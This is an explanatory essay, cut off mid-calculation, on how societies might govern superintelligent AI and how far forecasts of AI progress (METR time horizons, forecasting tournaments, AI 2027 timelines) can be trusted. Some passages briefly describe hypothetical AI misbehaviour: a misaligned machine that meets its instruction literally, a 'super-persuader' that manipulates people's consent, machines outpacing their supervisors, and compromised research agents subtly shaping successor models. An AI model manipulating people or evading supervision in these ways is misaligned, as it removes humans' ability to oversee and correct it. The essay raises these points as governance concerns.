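# How societies could manage superintelligent machines when nobody can predict the technology

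## What has to be managed, and who manages it now

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a group of them, that far outperforms the best people at almost all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would plan a cancer treatment better than the best oncologist and also design chips better than the best engineer. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, picture cheap machines taking over almost all human labour, including scientific research, and changing the world much faster than present institutions are used to. Managing such machines means deciding who may build them, what they may do and who answers for them. Until the mid-2010s, the subject was discussed mostly in conference papers and a few books. In September 2026, it came up at the United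 Nations Security Council.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The newest version of Claude, made by Anthropic, is an example.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a computer. On America.gov, a US government portal that opened on 29 September 2026, people can ask in plain language how a government service works. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that passport renewals should follow later in the year. Software that filled in the renewal form, paid the fee and filed the application by itself would be an agent, while software that only explained how to renew would not.

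Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggested that a misaligned machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Brundage (2015) quotes the remark in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The machine in this example follows its instruction but misses the purpose, though it is neither stupid nor hostile. If Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, making the machine more intelligent would not solve the problem.

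Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. An agent might find a cheaper way to train models, its developer might train a successor that way, and the successor might find something cheaper still. Bostrom wrote the speed of the process as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

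Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is. While people supply the effort, it grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself. Each gain in intelligence then increases the effort, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

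### How close the machines are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on 20 November 2026 that public models can complete, about half the time, mostly software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

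That still falls some way short of the definition. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, confirm that AI now writes most of the new code at several frontier laboratories, but they also note that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Whether superintelligence is near depends partly on what the speaker means by it. In late November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly. The progressive news site Common Dreams quoted both Wang and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk that superintelligence will come at all.

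The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same definition that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so it includes spam filters.

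Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress. Around then Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, would soon make the term compulsory. Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* reported that the commission had proposed no such rule and that the September order binds only executive agencies.

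This confusion causes practical problems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, by which they mean something like the machines in the opening paragraph, but an official who wrote about "superintelligence" in the same month may have meant a chatbot.

### Who decides today

The heads of a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have the most direct control. They choose when to train a model, how long to test it and whether to sell it. Wang's post illustrates how much depends on their goodwill. He wrote that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang didn't promise that Meta would slow down or stop, or call for the government to make it do so.

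A board has the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, but it may not be able to make the decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back in the job within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Investors rarely need such a confrontation to influence a company, because they decide how much computing power it can afford, which largely determines what it can train.

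Suppliers have less direct control. A cloud company rents out data centres and can cut a customer off, and a chip maker chooses whose order to fill first. *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Homeland Security Newswire's interview with Matan Chorev of the research institute RAND, lists chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy as the requirements for a frontier model. No emerging power has all of them, and even the United States and China depend on outsiders for key resources and inputs. Quite a few parties could therefore obstruct a project they disliked, though a supplier that refuses an order loses the sale and may only send the customer to a rival. Towns that can refuse a building permit also have a little of this power. In a Quinnipiac University poll that the Hindustan Times cites, 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

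National governments are the only ones on this list that can forbid, prosecute, seize or block exports. The American government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading companies, has so far preferred to ask for cooperation. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

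In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he instead offered testing with the laboratories, clearinghouses that coordinate the repair of software flaws, and existing law enforcement powers. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead, not to supervise the companies.

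Outside evaluators such as METR can test a model and publish what they find. They cannot stop a release, and American developers decide how much access evaluators get to unreleased models. Outside oversight may become slightly stronger. AI companies signed an accord with Trump in late September, which he called morally binding, and under it they are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, though they will choose and pay these auditors themselves. An independent committee that will judge whether the companies keep their word should meet by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported.

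### Three difficulties

Any attempt to improve on this arrangement runs into the same three difficulties.

Nobody knows what the technology will do, or when. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) finds that leading experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress, whether speed is desirable and what governments should do about it. The early replies to Bostrom's book show how deep the disagreement is. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many tasks using many separate mental tools. If so, there is no single place to improve it, and no one project should get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster, which casts doubt on the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio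 questioned the denominator, arguing that research might stall as complexity grows exponentially. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

A decade of progress has settled less of this than it should have, because the most useful figures are missing. Sarma and colleagues found that no frontier laboratory systematically reports how much of its research AI now does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a new model's improvement came from an AI's ideas. These are roughly the quantities in Bostrom's numerator. Even if a company announces that AI writes nearly all its code, outsiders cannot tell whether its research has sped up by a tenth or tripled in speed.

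Machines may come to outperform the people who supervise them. Ordinary supervision depends on an inspector who can follow the work or hire someone who can. A bank examiner, for example, has to be able to read the bank's books. Bostrom and colleagues consider the extreme case of a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any position or deal. A person's agreement would then prove nothing. They suggest that perhaps consent should count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, which may well be right, but someone would then have to check the adviser.

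AI research agents already pose a more ordinary version of the problem. They have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later AI systems.

Whoever controls the machines gains power over everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and so have had to keep at least some of them content. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime rule without wide support. They add that machines could also concentrate power through wealth. Income from capital is less evenly spread than income from wages, so machines that replace labour would shift money toward their owners. They suppose that most people would prefer certain power over their own life to a one-in-ten chance of power over ten lives. People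 can worry about concentrated power without agreeing on a forecast. Critics such as Prescod-Weinstein, who do not believe in superintelligence at all, worry about it more than about anything the software might do by itself.

Reducing one of these difficulties can also make another worse. Putting all dangerous development under one authority would end the race between companies, but it would make that authority the most valuable thing in the world to capture.

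### What policy should aim for

Brundage's main complaint about Bostrom's book was that its closing chapters, on society as a whole, were lucid but abstract, with few concrete suggestions. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn took up the same subject in a paper first drafted in 2016 and published in 2020. They present it as an attempt to start a conversation about how to govern in an era of superintelligence. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence is coming, and ask what would follow.

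Their obstacle is that people want different things from politics. They get round it by asking only about changes of direction. Take someone who gives a goal such as economic equality some weight $X$ today. If superintelligence would bring special circumstances $Y$, that person should give the goal a new weight, $f_Y(X)$. A socialist and a libertarian start from different values of $X$ and end at different weights, but the same circumstances may push both of them the same way. The authors call this a "vector field", after the mathematical map that attaches an arrow to every point. They group the arrows under four headings:

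| Heading | What would be special | What policy should aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous room for growth; a serious risk of destruction; careless races and other failures to coordinate; upheaval | Timely progress to safe superintelligence; affordable safety methods; drastic stabilising measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow; political order |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk; wealth and power may change hands; nobody knows who will win; vast new wealth | Some benefit for everyone; at least a little generosity toward many different values; continuity |
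| Population | Digital minds whose welfare may matter; copies in any number | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Unfamiliar, technical questions; very fast events; old norms that stop working | Wisdom and technical understanding; fast decisions, or the means to slow development down; rules that can adapt |

The argument for shared benefit is that people who bear the risk of building superintelligence should also share in the gain. If building it puts humanity at risk, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of that risk without having agreed to it, and anyone who cares about fairness at all should want her to benefit too.

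The argument for minimal generosity is that a small share of a much larger world output could support everyone. For 5% of output to pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year, output would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or roughly six doublings. In a world that rich, the poor would do almost as well under a stingy ruler as under a generous one, but far worse under a ruler who gave nothing. Policymakers should therefore focus less on raising the average level of altruism and more on making sure that it is never zero.

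If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, they could soon outnumber human voters. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit copying, or let elections go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

The scheme's weakness is that the authors do not rank its aims, some of which conflict. Stabilising the world in time might require a single global authority or intensive surveillance everywhere, while continuity requires keeping power no more concentrated than necessary. The authors leave concrete proposals to later work, but their aims provide tests for judging such proposals. The present arrangement does poorly on several of these tests. The people with the best technical understanding work for the companies, and none of the executives, investors, suppliers, officials and evaluators described above has a duty to the girl in Azerbaijan.

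### More than one machine

RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* argues that a distributed superintelligence already exists, made up of millions of models, agents and applications that together can do what no single model can. The paper accepts that superintelligence may also emerge from a single model, which is closer to the common picture of one enormous computer. On its account, the distributed kind gets its power by combining ordinary intelligence with the properties of machines, which can be copied perfectly, spread and run fast, store an extraordinary amount of information and cost little per use. Much of the effect, for instance on decisions and political talk, is hard to see.

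Calling this superintelligence stretches the word. A city or a stock market also does things that none of its members could, but it would be strange to say that either far outperforms the best people at almost all mental work. The point about governing holds whether or not the label fits. When rules for frontier models work, it is because only a handful of companies build those models and regulators can find each one. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or change it, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A state with perfect control over every frontier laboratory would still have to deal with the agents that people had built from models already in circulation.

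## How far forecasts of the technology can be trusted

Superintelligence may arrive before experts agree on when it will, so officials have to work from forecasts. Many of the people who make predictions about 2050 also made predictions about last year, so officials can at least check how accurate those earlier predictions were.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. Likewise, the truth should fall outside an 80% range about one time in five.

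Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. This is a different mistake from giving dates that are too early, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a superintelligent machine arrives in 2035. A forecaster who was 80% sure it would arrive between 2027 and 2029 was overconfident, and so was one who was 80% sure of 2045 to 2060. Someone who said 2027 to 2050, with a best guess of 2031, was four years early but not overconfident, and a planner could have used that forecast safely.

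The usual score for a yes-or-no prediction is the Brier score:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a completely wrong one scores 1. Exaggerating does not pay. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

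which is smallest when $p = q$.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. In 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. Measured by squared error, where lower is better, the forecasters scored $(0.023 - 1)^2 = 0.95$ and the experts scored 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

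That was a bad miss, but one miss does not prove bad calibration. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, and anyone who makes enough predictions will get a few badly wrong. Judging a forecaster fairly requires looking at all of their answers, including the unremarkable ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters are people with proven forecasting records, such as those who finished in the top 2% of a contest run by an American intelligence research agency. The participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

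By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI test results, and for these the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. The Brier scores below are calculated from those probabilities.

| Result | Superforecasters | Score | Domain experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
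| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Four misses in the same direction look worse than one, but not four times worse, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. A forecaster who got that wrong was likely to get everything in the table wrong.

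The same participants expected too much of green technology, so a reader can't correct their forecasts by assuming they were too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

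Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, though it still did not beat extending the trend.

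This is a little unfair to the participants, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. Extending a trend line also can't show when the trend will end. Recursive self-improvement would speed up progress and a shortage of chips or money would slow it down, and decision-makers most need to hear about such changes.

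The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views deserved trust, but participants who had forecast the near future well were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than those who had forecast it badly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already warned that tournaments suit such questions poorly, because feedback comes slowly and short-run events are poor stand-ins for the outcomes that matter. Older forecasts of AI are no better guide. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that experts and non-experts alike tended to place it 15 to 25 years away.

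The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

### The time-horizon graph

Since 2025, much of the argument about the speed of AI has concerned one graph. It shows the time horizon of successive models: the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that links each task's length to the model's chance of success. In essence the curve is

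$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time that the task takes a person and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model behind the first ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks in March 2023, o1 forty-minute tasks in December 2024 and GPT-5 three-hour tasks in August 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give the figure of 27 hours for November 2026 and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

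A 50% success rate is a low bar, as Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Mythos, had a 50% horizon of about sixteen hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The curve through those two figures, with $\beta$ at about 0.84, gives a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. These last two are extrapolations, not measurements, but they show how much the headline figure depends on the success rate. A 50% rate may be enough for the first draft of a program, but not for leaving a machine in charge of a payroll.

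Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the graph, as he explains in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that the tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them automatically, nobody else is involved, few penalize a single mistake, and nothing changes while the model is thinking. METR itself had rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. About a third of the tasks in the largest set also had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

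The human completion times are also unreliable. Witkin estimates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people its employees knew. METR also paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

METR itself disclosed many of these weaknesses, and it paid bonuses for speed. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the graph's creators has argued that its central findings survive such criticism. They might, because if the human times were all too long by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long by that factor, and the doubling time would not change. Suppose that real experts are ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Ten is a little over three doublings, so at 3.6 months each the whole graph would be running about a year early. That would matter a lot to someone choosing a date for a new law, but the graph would still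 be informative.

The argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task, which it may, because METR has often estimated the human times for its longest tasks instead of measuring them. The argument also does not address the problem of unrealistic tasks, since models could improve quickly on tidy problems and slowly on messy ones.

Data from inside the companies offer some check. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

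| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On this evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work is around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure, which supports Witkin. But the evidence also supports METR, because agents in October did the longer tasks more often than agents in March had done the shorter ones. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

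In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a much larger gap at 80% success. He calculates a horizon of about nine minutes on real work at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, compared with many hours on METR's scale for models of the same strength. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied. These findings can all be true because agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. A forecast based on the 50% graph will therefore be too early for any work that needs reliability.

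### Near misses and distant dates

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress looked faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

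By late November the best public model stood at 27 hours, close to her median and well inside her range. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to harder tasks, and the forecast period has some weeks left. So far, though, her January range has held up better than she expected in March, when she apologized for it.

A larger group's forecasts were less accurate. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published the Mythos figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the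 public's forecast and close to the other two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the forecasts and the Mythos result. The best 50% horizon has since risen from about 16 hours to 27. If the 80% horizon rose in proportion, it is now a little over five hours.

The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

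The two views are consistent because they concern different kinds of work. The time horizon covers software tasks with checkable answers. The 2050 question covers all mainly mental occupations, including lawyers, nurse managers and diplomats. It requires machines to outperform people on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The date therefore depends on the last occupation to meet that standard. A model that completes three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time could still be far from meeting it in every occupation.

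The 2050 figure is also less definite than it looks, because it applies only if most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. If it does happen, the forecast gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. An official who plans only for 2050 would therefore overlook a roughly one-in-five chance of needing to be ready within thirteen years.

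This combination of forecasts is harder to defend for anyone who expects fast recursive self-improvement, which would not take decades to get from long programming tasks to the last human occupation. The median expert must expect self-improvement to be weak or slow. That may be right, but the panel's shorter-term forecasts suggest a general reluctance to follow trends. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, even the old pace of one doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Expecting the trend to slow that much is a strong claim, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to trust forecasters who depart from a trend without explaining why.

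### The moving dates of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It depicts AI taking over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman programmer, though readers often took the scenario's timeline for the authors' best guess.

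During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved those medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

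The authors shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because new models had done better than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about half a year earlier. It rests on a judgment about how capable an automated coder must be, which measuring the speed of progress cannot settle.

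In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also assessed their own scenario. They concluded in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about eighteen months in reality. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5%.

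The overall grade depends on the method of averaging. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 65%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%. Progress on the time horizon was on schedule when compared with the curve the authors had meant to publish, but a third too slow when compared with the one they had published by mistake. The two were grading their own forecasts, which left room for leniency, but they published enough numbers for others to check the grades.

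In November the forecast dates jumped again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI was progressing at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human ones and no AI.

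In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also suspects that many people who changed their minds in November were responding to evidence they should have considered months earlier.

It is reasonable for forecasters to change their dates as new evidence arrives. The under-4% figure is more troubling because it suggests that the model's ranges were too narrow, even allowing for the speed-up being an estimate. Within twenty months, Lifland's dates moved about two years later and then more than two years earlier, although the milestone also changed. Anyone who uses such a date should allow for at least that much movement in either direction.

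### Why the errors persist

Tests become less informative as models improve. Scores on MMLU, the exam in the tournament, stopped rising at around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. A model can improve a great deal after that without scoring higher. The estimates in METR's graph become less precise once a model solves the hardest tasks, because nothing then limits them from above. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or to twenty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the set of tasks only that January, and the expanded set already contained few that the latest models failed.

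Harder tests cost more. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. An AI company can easily afford that, but a nonprofit would struggle to. Forecasters therefore tend to have the poorest measurements of the newest models, which are the ones they most want to know about.

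Forecasters also extrapolate from the tasks that are easiest to test. Models improve fastest at programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which lets developers train them by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in those two fields and cautioned that it might not extend to others. METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. Even among research tasks at OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

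Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that a test can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. If so, phrases like "twice as capable" have no clear meaning, and neither does much of the argument over whether progress is speeding up. Measuring tasks by how long they take people is an attempt to supply a proper scale, but a forty-hour task isn't necessarily ten times as hard as a four-hour one.

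Forecasters' interests may also affect how far their forecasts can be trusted. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies trying to outdo one another's time horizons while investors study the graph for signs of a slump. METR takes no money from the companies but accepts free computing credits. The AI Futures Project called for a pause in the same post that announced its earlier dates, and its office is one floor above METR's. A small circle of people produces the best-known measure and the best-known forecasts from it, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than it sounds. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a number to suit their interests.

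Better forecasts of the technology would still leave its effects on society uncertain. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The two groups nearly agreed when told to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, with medians of 20.5% and 18%.

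The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. Experts gave each event a probability above 18%, and superforecasters put each below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had tripled in speed. Eighteen people are too few to generalize from, but their answers suggest that a better test may not end the argument. Superforecasters could accept that AI was progressing faster and still expect physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the upheaval.

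### Reading a forecast

An official can get most of the value of a forecast, and avoid most of the harm, by following six steps that take an afternoon.

1. Read the question that the forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would pick that scenario as the best match, and the institute corrected its report after critics objected. Wording matters too. In an earlier survey, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, with examples of rare events beside them.

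2. Get the range. A median of 2030 could go with 2028 to 2033 or with 2027 to 2070, and these call for different preparations. If the forecaster offers only a date, ask for the years by which the chance reaches 10% and 90%.

3. Extend the trend with a ruler and compare. If the forecast departs from the line, there should be a stated reason, such as a shortage of chips or the automation of research.

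4. Look up what the same people said before, and score all of it. Then use the median of several forecasters who work from different evidence, since that did much better in the tournament than the typical individual.

5. Work out how far the evidence is from the decision. A 50% time horizon on tidy software tasks says little about whether a tax office can leave an agent alone with its records. For that, the official needs the success rate on the office's own work, and the cost of each failure.

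6. Ask what result in the next six months would move the forecast, and by how much. Write down the answer with the date. A forecaster who cannot name one is offering an opinion that nobody will be able to score.

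## Choosing rules that still work when the forecast is wrong

An official who follows those six steps will usually end up with a wide range of dates and experts who disagree. Waiting for the experts to agree is also a policy, and it may be a bad one.

Planners call uncertainty deep when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, defines it more fully as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value them. Superintelligence meets all three conditions. Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how intelligence grows, experts and superforecasters disagree about the odds, and people would disagree sharply about whether a world full of digital minds was good.

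People often respond to uncertainty by planning as if their best guess were correct. The economist Manski (2019) calls this "as-if optimization" in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. When several advisers do this from different assumptions, they make contradictory predictions, which Manski (2026) calls "dueling certitudes" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. For example, one adviser might assume superintelligence by 2028 and recommend emergency powers, while another assumes slow progress and recommends leaving the companies alone. Neither has a plan in case their assumption is wrong.

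### Three worlds and three policies

Suppose a government is considering three policies and thinks AI may develop in one of three ways. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, and 0 means life goes on much as it does now.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and manageable | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Pace | 8 | 7 | −20 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under "proceed", companies develop AI as fast as they like. Under "pace", they go more slowly and test at each stage, which gives up some of the benefit but prevents most of the damage. A halt gives up the benefit and avoids the damage.

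A government that knows the probabilities can work out each policy's expected value, which is the average of its scores weighted by how likely each world is. Let $p$ be the probability of the dangerous world, and let the other two be equally likely. The expected values are then

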